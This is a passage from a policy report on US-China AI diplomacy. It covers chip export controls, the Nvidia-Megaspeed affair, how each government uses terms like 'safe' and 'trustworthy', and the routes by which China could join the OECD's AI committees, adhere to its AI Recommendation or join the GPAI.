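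American officials were divided. BIS issued the rule but said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Bessent had complained of delays at the Commerce Department, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump reportedly postponed tougher limits before his trip and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." A Chinese negotiator might conclude that summits are a way to delay American controls, which is what opponents of the talks fear.

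### The Nvidia affair

The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American officials suspect her of being a Chinese spy and have been looking into whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips to China. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said* (2026) reported that both companies deny wrongdoing. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied for him.

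Huang testified in private to two House committees for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. He said he did not believe the relationship had compromised national security. But Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged that some American chips had reached China in breach of the rules, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Republican majority published that summary to make a case against him, so the full transcript will be a better guide.

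The affair had little visible effect on the November talks. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It will probably affect American politics more. Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, and he now has less standing to argue against them. Meeks plans public hearings after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned that the scandal could revive hostility to China in Washington.

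American officials who propose joint technical work with Chinese institutes will have to defend it before congressional committees. Some will decide proposing it isn't worth the trouble, even if the work carries little risk.

### How OECD members see China

The OECD's members have had an official policy of closer cooperation with China since 2007, when their ministers resolved to treat it as a key partner. The policy aims to bring Chinese practice closer to OECD standards in selected areas. Business at OECD, which represents companies in the organisation's work, says in *China Expert Group* that the policy takes account of China "as a cooperation partner, economic competitor and systemic rival". Where problems persist, members discuss how to respond in a separate Informal Reflection Group on China, led by OECD ambassadors.

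One practical objection to inviting China to more meetings on AI is that delegates could not speak frankly about Chinese models with Chinese officials in the room. Members could address this by inviting China to discuss definitions or incident reporting, and keeping their discussion of Chinese companies for a members' meeting. Chinese officials would know about the other meeting, however, and it would confirm their complaint that members settle the important questions without them.

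Allied governments have differing interests. Australia and Japan, both OECD members, met Trump and India's leader in Manila on 17 November as part of the Quad, a group of the four countries. Trump used the meeting to seek closer cooperation on AI and less dependence on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals. The new chip rule puts other partners in a difficult position. Chip designers in Israel, an OECD member, must already have American approval to get the easier treatment that designers in many allied countries receive. Singapore, which takes part in both forums, is now on a list of places from which Washington thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. Its government has asked the United States to clarify how legitimate companies can keep their access, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

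Governments like Singapore's have some reasons Washington lacks for welcoming Chinese participation. They trade with both the United States and China, and they have more to lose if governments must choose between American and Chinese AI standards. They could act as go-betweens in the OECD and the network, but a country that depends on American licences for its chips will be cautious about defying Washington on China's behalf.

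### Whether talks help a rival

The argument against talking to China about AI rests on five claims:

1. Leadership in AI will bring lasting economic and military power.
2. China is close enough behind the United States that small gains could matter.
3. Talks on safety would give China knowledge or concessions that it could not easily get elsewhere.
4. The United States would learn less from the talks than China would.
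5. Governments cannot keep talks on safety apart from trade in technology.

Most people on both sides of the debate accept some version of the claim about power, but they disagree about whether the race has an end. If one country can win outright, every month of lead is valuable. If AI keeps developing indefinitely, as Werbach thought the Biden administration had assumed, both countries will live with powerful AI for a long time and need ways to prevent accidents.

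Officials in Washington have made conflicting statements about how close China is to the United States in AI. Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot", and Bessent thinks that Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If they are right, discussing incident reports can't do much to close the gap. McGuire's view that China is close enough to hope to catch up makes the objection stronger, but the objection applies mainly to technical secrets, which neither an OECD working party nor a summit needs to discuss.

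The claim about knowledge matters most, and it is much stronger for some activities than for others. Werbach pointed out that many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown flaws in software, also have military or intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give them up. A detailed account of how testers made a model attack a network could teach readers to do the same, while an agreed definition of a serious incident could not. The OECD and the summits publish most of what they produce, so the objection applies far more to the network of institutes.

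Whether the United States would gain less depends on what it asks for. American companies keep their best models closed, while leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of theirs, so American researchers can already study many Chinese models without China's permission. Joint talks would add little to that research, but American officials could learn what Chinese regulators do after an accident and which incidents Chinese companies report to them. If Bessent is right that Chinese models are dangerous, he has a strong reason to want this information.

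The reply to the last claim is that the two governments can discuss a few shared dangers without discussing chips. Bessent himself argued this when he said that keeping a human in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Werbach offered the Cold War as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked to prevent accidental nuclear war while remaining adversaries. The comparison is imperfect because the same AI research serves both commerce and war. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested to VOA that the two countries start by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. They could do that without revealing their methods.

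AI and trade have not been kept fully separate. Officials held talks on AI in September as part of consultations on the economy and trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The same teams may well treat the two subjects as parts of one bargain. Beijing could also cite the commerce ministry's complaint that the chip rule departed from the leaders' consensus as a reason to link them later.

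Events in early 2027 will test the objection and the reply better than either side's predictions can. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and data centres with large Chinese customers must have licences by 17 February. If Chinese officials keep attending AI meetings through both dates without asking for chips in return, that will support the reply. The objection will be stronger if Beijing cancels a round or Washington softens a control to save one. Trump's reported delay of the rule before his Shenzhen trip supports the objection, but he seems to have been protecting the summit as a whole, and the rule came out before he arrived.

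The claim about knowledge is easier to test in advance. Before each meeting, American agencies could compare what they plan to share with published research and hold back anything new that has an offensive use. If what remains is enough for a useful meeting, the United States gives up little by talking. The agencies could also record whether they learn anything new from Chinese delegates, and a year of learning nothing would be a good reason to stop. The gap between the best American and Chinese models would be a poor measure of the talks' effect, because chips, spending and published research affect it far more than talks between officials do.

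## What safe, trustworthy and responsible AI means to each side

Despite their disputes over chips and institutions, the United States and China have both accepted the G20 AI Principles, the Bletchley Declaration and two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI. None of these texts is legally binding, so a diplomat who wants to build on them has to find out how firmly each government accepted a given phrase and what it would do at home to honour it.

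### The OECD and G20 texts compared

The OECD's five AI principles are for everyone who builds, runs or is affected by AI. Under the principle on growth and well-being, all of these people should aim for results such as less inequality and a healthier environment. Under the principle on values, those who build or run AI should add safeguards such as human oversight. Transparency means telling people when they are dealing with AI and giving anyone it harms enough information to challenge the result. A safe system must work properly even when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Accountability means each organisation answers for its own part.

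The G20's digital ministers (2019) met in Tsukuba, Japan, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its text. They attached five AI principles to their statement, copying the OECD's wording and changing little beyond the spelling. They left out the OECD's preamble and its definitions of terms such as "AI system".

The G20 text has the same words on human rights and democratic values that some people assume keep China away from the OECD text. Under clause 1.2(a) of the ministers' annex, organisations that build or run AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" throughout a system's life. The clause also lists freedom, privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. China's ministers accepted the statement, and Xi Jinping was among the leaders who welcomed the principles in Osaka at the end of that month, so China can't easily argue that these words are unacceptable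 in themselves.

China can argue that it accepted the G20 AI principles only weakly. In Osaka, G20 leaders committed themselves to a "human-centered approach" to AI but only welcomed the principles, which they described as non-binding. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks summit promises, lists the human-centered approach as a commitment but puts the welcome for the principles in brackets. G20 ministers had earlier "supported" the five principles but only "took note" of the recommendations to governments, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a text without endorsing it.

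G20 ministers went further in 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency. According to Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers Agree to Realize Digital Technologies*, they supported both halves of the text, and each committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities". They also published examples of national policies. Their 2020 statement is better to cite to a Chinese official than the Osaka declaration because it includes a promise to act, though each government may choose what to do. Formally adhering to the OECD text would still commit China to more.

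The OECD text has also changed since the G20 copied it. China would now have to accept the version of 2024, which differs from the one it welcomed in these ways:

| Principle | G20 text of 2019 | What the OECD added or changed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and well-being | Less inequality, protection of nature, sustainable development | Environmental sustainability by name |
| Values | Rule of law, human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy; "capacity for human determination" | Human rights and democratic values now in the heading; misinformation; freedom of expression; "human agency and oversight"; misuse |
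| Transparency | People know when they are dealing with AI and can understand and challenge a result | A system's capabilities and limits; the sources of its data, where feasible and useful |
| Safety | No unreasonable safety risk; traceable decisions; risk management | Security risks; override, repair and safe shutdown; reliable information |
| Accountability | Organisations answer for how their systems work | Traceability and risk management, moved from the safety principle; responsible business conduct; labour and intellectual property rights |

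### The additions of 2024

The clauses on misinformation and free expression would probably be the hardest for China to accept, and the G20 text contains no precedent for them. The OECD now says that organisations should address false information amplified by AI while respecting freedom of expression, a condition it repeats under safety. In its five-year report, the OECD (2024) explained that people need accurate and varied sources to use their freedom to seek, receive and share ideas. The Chinese government also opposes AI disinformation, so it could accept the clause on false information much more easily than the condition on free expression.

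The United States accepted the OECD's revised AI Principles under President Biden and is still an Adherent, but Trump administration officials may not want to defend the clause on misinformation or the new words on environmental sustainability. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies and agencies. A Chinese delegate could fairly ask why China should accept wording that Washington is dropping at home.

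The clause on stopping AI systems is more promising. The OECD added it, according to its report, because of the discussion at Bletchley Park about humans losing control of AI. China took part in that discussion, and its stated policy on human control is, if anything, stronger. China could therefore accept the clause without changing its position.

### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

China set out its own principles in October 2023 in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Its ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the initiative to the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). China (2025) submitted it again that November as its contribution to a UN panel on science and technology, so it is still a fair guide to official policy.

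Much of the initiative matches the OECD principles. The Chinese government called for AI that increases human well-being, systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict, and the protection of personal data. It opposed bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. It also wanted clear responsibilities for the organisations involved and proposed testing AI according to its level of risk. The initiative lists democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values", although Chinese officials understand democracy to include their own political system.

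China's initiative refers to respecting "the rights and interests of humanity" and never uses the phrase "human rights". The Chinese text uses *renlei quanyi* rather than *renquan*, the usual term for human rights. The difference matters because a person can assert human rights against their own government, whereas the interests of humanity are collective and governments usually speak for them. The initiative also has no equivalent of the G20 clause that would let people challenge an AI decision that harmed them.

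China added a concern with sovereignty that the OECD text lacks. China says that companies supplying AI abroad should obey local law, and that no one should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". China objects to disinformation in this context, so its objection would clearly cover a foreign campaign to discredit the Chinese government but might not cover a government misleading its own citizens.

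### The Bletchley phrase and the UN resolutions

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, mentions human rights, unlike the initiative. Its signatories promised to work together for "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe", and the UK government repeated the phrase in its own statement as chair of the summit.

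The signatories did not define any of these adjectives. They did say they were most worried about deliberate misuse and AI that does not follow human intentions, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, so "safe" has some definite meaning for frontier AI. But they agreed that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so either government could claim to honour the phrase by following its own law.

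The UN General Assembly's American-led resolution of March 2024 comes closer to a shared definition. It describes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as, among other things, human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and responsible, protecting privacy and fully respecting human rights. It covers only non-military AI. States also called on one another not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. China co-sponsored the resolution, which was a more deliberate act than letting it pass by consensus.

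The Chinese-led resolution of July 2024, on AI capacity in developing countries, built on the American-led resolution of that March and also left out military uses. It called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. The United States supported it while restricting China's access to chips, presumably because American officials did not think the phrase covered national security controls. Chinese officials could make a similar argument about the March resolution's language on human rights. The General Assembly has no regular procedure for checking whether states follow either resolution.

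The March resolution is still the best starting point for common wording. It uses the words "safe," "trustworthy" and "responsible," and both governments actively supported it. Its main weakness is that the American officials who drafted it served under a previous president.

### How each side uses the words

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues studied what each country writes for its own audience. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, from governments, companies and experts, and left out international declarations. For each topic, they rated the overlap between the two sides' understanding as strong, moderate or weak.

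The overlap was strong on transparency and reliability, moderate on bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. The two sides agreed less about how to govern AI than about its risks, with weak overlap on risk assessments and legal liability. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American evidence came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The findings are therefore a better guide to China's current position than to the American one. The findings also depend on the judgement of the researchers, who settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate a formal measure of reliability.

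**Safe.** American agencies usually separate safety from security. In NIST's framework, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, and a secure one withstands attacks and unauthorised access. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). The foreign ministry's Chinese text of the 2023 initiative lists *anquan* first among the qualities AI should have, and the official English version translates it as "secure". The English versions of the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) and the foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) use "safety" in what looks like the same list.

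*Anquan* can also refer to order in society. The initiative makes AI development conditional on "ensuring social security", which in the Chinese refers to this kind of order, not to pensions. Someone reading only the English could easily miss that public order is part of what the Chinese government means by safe AI.

China's idea of safe AI includes control over political content. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. A model that criticises the Communist Party can therefore be considered unsafe even if it endangers nobody.

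Content control also affects how Chinese testers treat dangers that Americans worry about. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had classified hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American evaluators instead ask how much a model helps someone make a weapon, compared with what they could find without it. A model that refused to name a poison might pass a content test but still guide a persistent user through making one.

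The two approaches may be converging. The academy later renamed its category "bottom lines/red lines". A 2024 safety standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee covered the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, although the committee removed the passage from a later draft.

Siddiqui and colleagues observed that the Trump administration avoids talking about "safety", and the American institute has dropped the word from its name. "Secure" is now probably easier for both governments to accept. It is also more ambiguous, because the Chinese could take it to include political control, so a joint text that uses the word should specify the harm to be prevented.

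In the OECD text and NIST's framework, "trustworthy" is an umbrella term for the qualities that would give people good reason to rely on a system, including safety, fairness, privacy and openness about how it works. The Chinese initiative uses the term more narrowly, for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It doesn't specify who the reviewers are, but in Chinese practice the government is the most important one.

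Still, the meanings agree in some details. NIST defines transparency by how much information about a system is available to its users, and Chinese standards also require providers to disclose information about their models. NIST defines a reliable system as one that performs "as required, without failure", and Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese ministries and researchers use the word similarly. Privacy is a poor basis for a joint text because the two governments' documents share little beyond endorsing the word.

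The OECD uses "responsible" mainly for organisations, which should answer for the AI systems they build or run. The Bletchley signatories said developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Siddiqui and colleagues found that some Chinese documents put more pressure on companies to answer to their users, a theme largely absent from the American texts on developing new rules.

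Both governments also apply the word "responsible" to military AI, but they have not agreed on what it requires. In its initiative, China asked major countries to be "prudent and responsible" in developing military AI. The United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023, which China did not join.

### One clause in practice: human oversight

Both governments have accepted human oversight of AI in several forms. The G20 text includes "capacity for human determination", and the Bletchley Declaration includes "appropriate human oversight". China made human control of AI one of its main points at the UN Security Council in July 2023, according to a summary in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). In its initiative, China asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

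Suppose a company wants to offer the public an AI assistant that can write, shop and send messages for its users, and each government must show that it complies with the clause.

American officials could point to NIST's framework, which recommends that developers monitor a system after release and plan for appeals, override, shutdown and incidents. A developer could ignore this advice without breaking any general federal law. Federal agencies face stricter rules. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires them to provide human oversight and a means of appeal when they use AI for high-impact decisions. The American evidence would therefore consist mostly of guidance, the agencies' own practice and policies that companies had chosen to publish.

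Chinese officials would have more binding rules to show. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. If the service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report to the regulator. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, require "manual intervention" to ensure that front pages and lists of popular searches show material in line with "mainstream values". The Chinese evidence would include filings, inspections and records of content that companies had removed.

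Both governments could truthfully claim to comply. But in the American case the human in charge would usually be a company employee or a user, while in the Chinese case it would ultimately be a regulator with a strong interest in what the assistant says. Neither side's evidence would show that anyone could stop the assistant if thousands of copies began doing damage at once.

The OECD's clause on override and safe shutdown would be easier to check. A company could hold a drill in which a named employee orders a halt and observers measure how long every copy takes to stop. The company would not need to reveal the model's weights or training methods. The two governments would still disagree about who may order a shutdown and for what reasons, because the power to stop a dangerous system can also be used to shut down one whose output a government dislikes. They could agree that the mechanism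 must work and leave those questions to national law.

### A test for real agreement

Negotiators can use the same method on any phrase before they put it in a joint text:

1. They write five or six short cases that the phrase might cover, in both languages, including one that would be uncomfortable for each government.
2. Officials who apply the rules at home answer separately. They state whether each case complies, who would have to act and what evidence would prove a breach.
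3. The two sides exchange their written answers before discussing them.
4. Each side identifies something that it would have to change or could be caught doing wrong.

The United States and China agree on what "safe, trustworthy and responsible" means if their answers and evidence match and the phrase could require each side to give something up. If their answers match but their evidence does not, they share an aim that neither can check, and they should first agree on how to measure it. If their answers differ, they share only the vocabulary, so they could still use the phrase in a general declaration but should not build joint work on it.

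Published documents suggest how some phrases would do. These are predictions, and the officials' answers might be different.

| Phrase | Case | Likely answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | A medical system makes far more errors in hospitals than in its tests | Both would call it a fault that the developer must correct | Real agreement |
| Safe shutdown | A company cannot stop all copies of its assistant | Both would call it a breach, but differ on who may order a halt | Mostly real |
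| Safe from misuse | A model refuses to name a poison but helps a user make it in stages | The Americans would see a serious failure; the Chinese answer might depend on whether the output counted as banned content | Partial |
| Free of disinformation | A user publishes a false AI-written story about an official | The Chinese would expect the platform to remove it; the Americans would mostly leave it to the courts | Shared vocabulary |
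| Respect for human rights | Police use AI to identify people at a peaceful protest | The Americans would ask whether it violated protesters' rights; the Chinese would probably treat it as ordinary policing | Shared vocabulary |

The test works badly if the cases are too easy, since nobody will defend a medical system that kills patients. Diplomats might also agree to answers that regulators at home would never apply, so it would be better for the regulators to answer. A government that expects its answers to leak will give its public position, so the two sides should probably try the test first in unofficial talks between experts.

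If the two governments had agreed on a term but understood it differently, the difference would become clear once they reported what they had done. For example, both might have promised human oversight, but China might report how many posts it had removed while the United States reported how many companies had published a policy. Their officials would then need to go back to the cases and write a narrower clause.

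## How China could join the OECD's AI work

China can take part in the OECD's AI work in five ways without becoming an OECD member. Its officials can attend single meetings of the Digital Policy Committee, or China can accept a standing place there. It can also adhere to the AI Recommendation, apply to join the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), or seek nearly all the rights that members have in the committee. Each step requires more of China than the one before, and every other government involved has a chance to refuse the last two.

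China doesn't have to take these steps in order. The OECD's *Participation Plan Digital Policy Committee* still listed India as only an Invitee in May 2023. Yet India was a founding member of the GPAI, and it chaired the partnership in 2024, according to the concept note for the GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work (GPAI 2024).

China now has the weakest connection to this work among the OECD's five Key Partners. Brazil and South Africa are Participants in the committee, and India belongs to the GPAI. Indonesia became a candidate for OECD membership in 2024, so its officials can attend most committee meetings, according to the OECD's *Participation Plan Committee on Fiscal Affairs*.

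### What the three ranks allow

The OECD Council set the terms for non-members in a resolution (OECD 2022). The bureau in the table is the small group of delegates who prepare a committee's work between meetings.

| | Invitee | Participant | Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Single meetings or agenda items, by invitation | All meetings, except confidential discussions | All meetings, except on new OECD members and on adherence to texts it has not accepted |
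| Speaking | When the chair allows it | Yes, and may propose agenda items | Yes, and may sit in the bureau |
| Decisions | No part | No part | Takes part |
| Bound by the committee's conclusions | No | Only if it expressly agrees | Yes, unless it says otherwise |
| Main duties | Attend and contribute | Contribute substantially and supply information the committee requires | The same, plus statistics and adherence to a list of OECD texts |
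| Fee in the Digital Policy Committee, 2026 | None | 14,100 euros a year | 26,700 euros a year |

China can afford the fees. A Participant in the digital committee paid 13,800 euros in 2024, and the fee has since risen only with French inflation. GPAI membership costs 20,500 euros in 2026, according to the OECD, and under the terms of the merger a GPAI member that is also a Participant pays only the GPAI fee. Associate status in the committee and GPAI membership would together cost China 47,200 euros, even if it paid both fees in full. China already pays 63,200 euros a year for the OECD's project on profit shifting, the rate for countries that joined before 2016.

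### Single meetings

The committee and its Working Party on AI Governance can invite Chinese officials to a meeting at any time. China is on the approved list, and committees can invite a Key Partner at this level without seeking the Council's approval again. China pays nothing, has no duty to report and can decline any invitation.

The rank also gives very limited access. The committee can restrict an invitation to one agenda item, and Chinese officials would have to leave whenever the chair declared a discussion confidential. They also could not attend a discussion of whether another country should adhere to the AI Recommendation, because China has not adhered to it.

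These limits should make a first meeting easier for members to accept. The clause on safe shutdown would be a good subject, because China could accept it without changing its policy. A Chinese regulator could explain what a company must do when its service goes wrong, and an American official could explain what NIST advises. Neither would need to reveal anything about a particular model.

The United States could propose such an item through the working party's bureau, where it had a seat in 2024. It could also quietly keep China out, by objecting when members discuss whom to invite or by asking the chair to make the item confidential. Outsiders would probably never learn which government had objected, so Chinese officials who want to attend should ask several members for support before they ask the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff.

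The main danger is that nothing follows the first invitation. China has been an Invitee in the OECD's committee on industry and innovation since April 2013, and it was still one when the OECD updated that committee's plan in 2024. The OECD has also listed China as an Invitee in its Development Assistance Committee since February 2013. If a committee invites Chinese officials to one meeting on AI and then to nothing related within a year, the first invitation was only a courtesy.

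### The invitation of 2006

On 13 July 2006 the OECD Council invited Brazil, China and South Africa to become Participants in the digital committee. South Africa accepted within a year, but other countries have taken much longer. Brazil accepted in October 2018, more than 12 years after it was invited, and Singapore took almost 11 years to accept its 1998 invitation. China had not accepted by May 2023, but the committee's plan still listed the offer as open.

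Chinese officials do not seem to have explained the delay in public, and the plan gives no reason for it. OECD rules require a committee to explain why it keeps inviting a country as an Invitee for four years or more without proposing a higher rank, but that rule does not help here because the Council has already offered China one.

India and Indonesia had also left their 2013 invitations unanswered a decade later, which suggests that distrust of the OECD isn't the whole explanation. A Participant has to pay a fee and supply information but gains no vote, and a large country can expect committees to invite it anyway when they want its views. A Chinese ministry could easily conclude that becoming a Participant offers too little in return.

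Participant status is more useful now than it was in 2006, when the committee dealt mainly with telecommunications and the internet. A Participant can now follow all the regular work on AI and put its own subjects on the agenda. It may also have a better chance of helping to draft new texts. The OECD's list of the experts who prepared the AI Principles in 2018 and 2019 includes two Russians and a Singaporean official, and Russia and Singapore were both Participants at the time. Ukraine's government approved documents in October 2024 to begin joining the committee, and the prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said this would give Ukraine access to information and partnerships, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine to strengthen cooperation with OECD in digital and regulatory policy sector*.

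China would only have to accept its old invitation in writing to the Secretariat. It should do this instead of making a new application, because a single member can defeat a non-member's application by objecting within 15 days. To withdraw the invitation, the Council would have to amend the committee's plan by mutual agreement, so the United States could not cancel it alone. The United States could still press the chair to hold more of the useful discussions in confidential session.

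American officials could also help simply by telling Beijing that they would welcome its acceptance. This would not conflict with the administration's rejection of global governance, because a Participant has no part in decisions. The stronger American objection is that Chinese delegates would hear more than they contributed. The committee can respond because it reviews each Participant every two years and can suspend one that fails to meet its obligations for 12 months.

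Chinese officials also have reason to hesitate, because they would have to assume that OECD members might suspend China in a crisis over Taiwan. Russia had been a Participant since the 1990s when the Council suspended it on 8 March 2022, 12 days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The suspension took effect immediately, although the normal notice period is 12 months. China would lose little beyond its seat if it were suspended, but both countries should avoid making the committee their only channel for anything urgent.

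### Adhering to the AI Recommendation

The Recommendation invites non-members to "take due account of, and adhere to" it. A government can adhere without any particular status in the committee and pays no fee. The text does not describe a review of governments that wish to adhere, but OECD rules on partners mention closed discussions of whether a country may adhere to a legal text, so members evidently consider each case. Before sending a formal letter, a Chinese official would be wise to ask the Secretariat whether any member intends to object.

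Nine non-members that have adhered can be identified by name: the eight on the OECD's list of December 2023 and Saudi Arabia.

| Non-member Adherent | Place in the Digital Policy Committee, May 2023 | GPAI member in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Participant | Yes |
| Brazil | Participant and candidate for OECD membership | Yes |
| Egypt | Participant | No |
| Malta | None listed | Yes |
| Peru | Candidate for OECD membership | No |
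| Romania | Candidate for OECD membership | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Invitee | Yes |
| Singapore | Participant | Yes |
| Ukraine | Invitee | No |

These nine and the 38 members add up to the OECD's latest total, so the Saudi Gazette's count of ten non-members was probably one too high. Negotiators who need an exact list should get it from the Secretariat.

Saudi Arabia is the most useful precedent for China. It was an Invitee, as China is, and although it is a monarchy without an elected national parliament, it accepted a text that refers to human rights and democratic values. An American or European delegate who wanted to reject China because of its political system would have to explain why Saudi Arabia was acceptable. But if a government can adhere without changing how it treats its critics, China's adherence would not prove much about its conduct.

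An Adherent's practical work is mostly reporting. Twice a year the OECD asks national contacts to update its database of AI policies through a form covering each policy's description, budget and target groups. In December 2023 it also sent officials a questionnaire about difficulties in applying the principles, and used the answers in its report to the Council. Reporting is voluntary, but if China stopped reporting, other governments could see the gap in the database.

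China could start reporting before it adheres, as other governments have. In January 2024 about 170 of the initiatives in the database, or one in six, came from outside the Adherents and the European Union. Chinese officials could enter their rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms and safety testing, which are already public. This would take little effort and would show whether they are willing to answer follow-up questions from other governments.

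For the United States, the main benefit of Chinese adherence is that China would report on the same subjects, in the same format, as American allies do. The main drawback is that Beijing could claim credit for principles it applied selectively. American diplomats could reduce that risk by making their support conditional on regular reporting. They would be in a weak position to insist on every clause, though, since their own administration has turned against some of the language on misinformation.

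China might also try to adhere to the Recommendation while stating that it will apply it according to national conditions, much as the G20's digital ministers did in 2020. Members should check what such a statement would exclude. A general reference to national law is probably harmless, because each government already decides how to carry out the Recommendation. But a statement that removed the right to challenge a harmful AI decision would leave out one of the few clauses an ordinary person could use.

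### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI membership would give China more influence than adherence would, because all members have equal rights. GPAI's Plenary, which meets at least twice a year, approves the work programme, the budget, new members and published reports by consensus, so China could block a decision just as the United States can.

The main reason to expect resistance is that the OECD decides by consensus. A Chinese delegate could hold up a report that criticised Chinese practice or oppose a new member that Beijing disliked. Delegates from the United States and every other member country can already do both. Governments are therefore more cautious about whom they admit than they would be in a body that votes by majority.

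The partnership's entry requirements have become stricter since the merger. India, Senegal and Serbia had not adhered to the Recommendation as of December 2023, but they entered the merged body because GPAI members had accepted principles copied word for word from the Recommendation into the partnership's own terms. China can fairly say that it welcomed a nearly identical text at the G20, but a new country must now adhere to the Recommendation itself, including the clauses that the OECD added in 2024.

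According to the OECD, a new member must also actively promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights" and show that it can nominate qualified experts. China could easily meet the expert requirement. The human rights condition is a matter of judgement, so any member could cite it against China. Members must keep meeting these conditions after they join, but the published rules do not set out how the partnership would deal with a member that no longer met them.

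The application process is simple. A country writes to the Secretariat, and if this first inquiry goes well, it fills in a form, which the members see exactly as submitted. While they consider it, the members may invite the country to meetings. If they approve the application, the country and the OECD exchange letters.

China could therefore gain some access just by applying. But members could leave its application undecided for years without any government having to announce a veto. The partnership says it tries to consider applications promptly, but it sets no deadline. China would be sensible to ask in its application for a date by which members will respond. If they still had not responded a year after that date, that would amount to a refusal.

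The OECD (2024) said that the partnership wanted to welcome developing and emerging economies committed to the Recommendation. Since then, only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined, raising membership from 44 countries to 46. Both adhered to the Recommendation before joining, as China would have to.

If members will not admit China, they have several lesser options:

- The Plenary can admit China to its meetings as an observer, by consensus. Observers can speak but not decide.
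- Ministers can invite countries that they agree on to discuss a particular theme.
- The Secretariat can invite individual experts to the working groups, in order to broaden the range of disciplines and regions.

Inviting experts is the easiest option because the rules let the Secretariat do it without a vote on each person. A Chinese specialist in testing or standards could contribute to a draft without committing the Chinese government to it, so the OECD could not treat the specialist's agreement as China's. The United States could help by not objecting and by telling its own experts that they may take part. If Chinese experts contribute for two years and no Chinese official comments on the results, their work has probably not reached the government.

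### Associate status

Associate status is the hardest step and the only one that depends on already holding a lower status. The digital committee normally expects a candidate to have been an active Participant for a significant period. It also expects the candidate to have well-developed digital policies and to be able to enforce them and supply data. In May 2023 the committee had no Associates, so China would be asking for a status that Singapore and Brazil did not have.

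A candidate must adhere to 11 OECD Recommendations and two ministerial declarations. Several would cause China little trouble, such as those on broadband, mobile roaming, the environment and children online. Three groups would be much harder:

- The principles for internet policy ask governments to protect the free flow of information across borders and to keep the internet open. China blocks many foreign news sites and social networks.
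- The privacy guidelines ask governments to keep national security exceptions as few as possible and to make them public. Together with the Recommendation on access to data, they also favour sending data across borders with suitable safeguards. Chinese law requires a security assessment before companies can send some kinds of data abroad.
- The declaration that ministers adopted in the Canary Islands in 2022 ties digital policy to human rights and democratic values. China would find it easier to accept such words in one clause of the AI Recommendation than as the basis of a whole programme.

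The internet principles would probably be the hardest for Beijing to accept, because China could not comply without dismantling controls it considers essential to its security. Recommendations are not binding, so China could adhere to the principles and then ignore them. OECD members would then have to decide whether to accept a promise they knew was false, and the United States would be right to object.

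The United States could veto China's becoming an Associate, because the Council must approve each Associate by mutual agreement. Every proposal to add one must also go to the OECD's External Relations Committee for discussion. The United States could help only by supporting a shorter list of texts, which other members might resist. Neither country should spend much effort on Associate status in the next few years.

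### What China did in other committees

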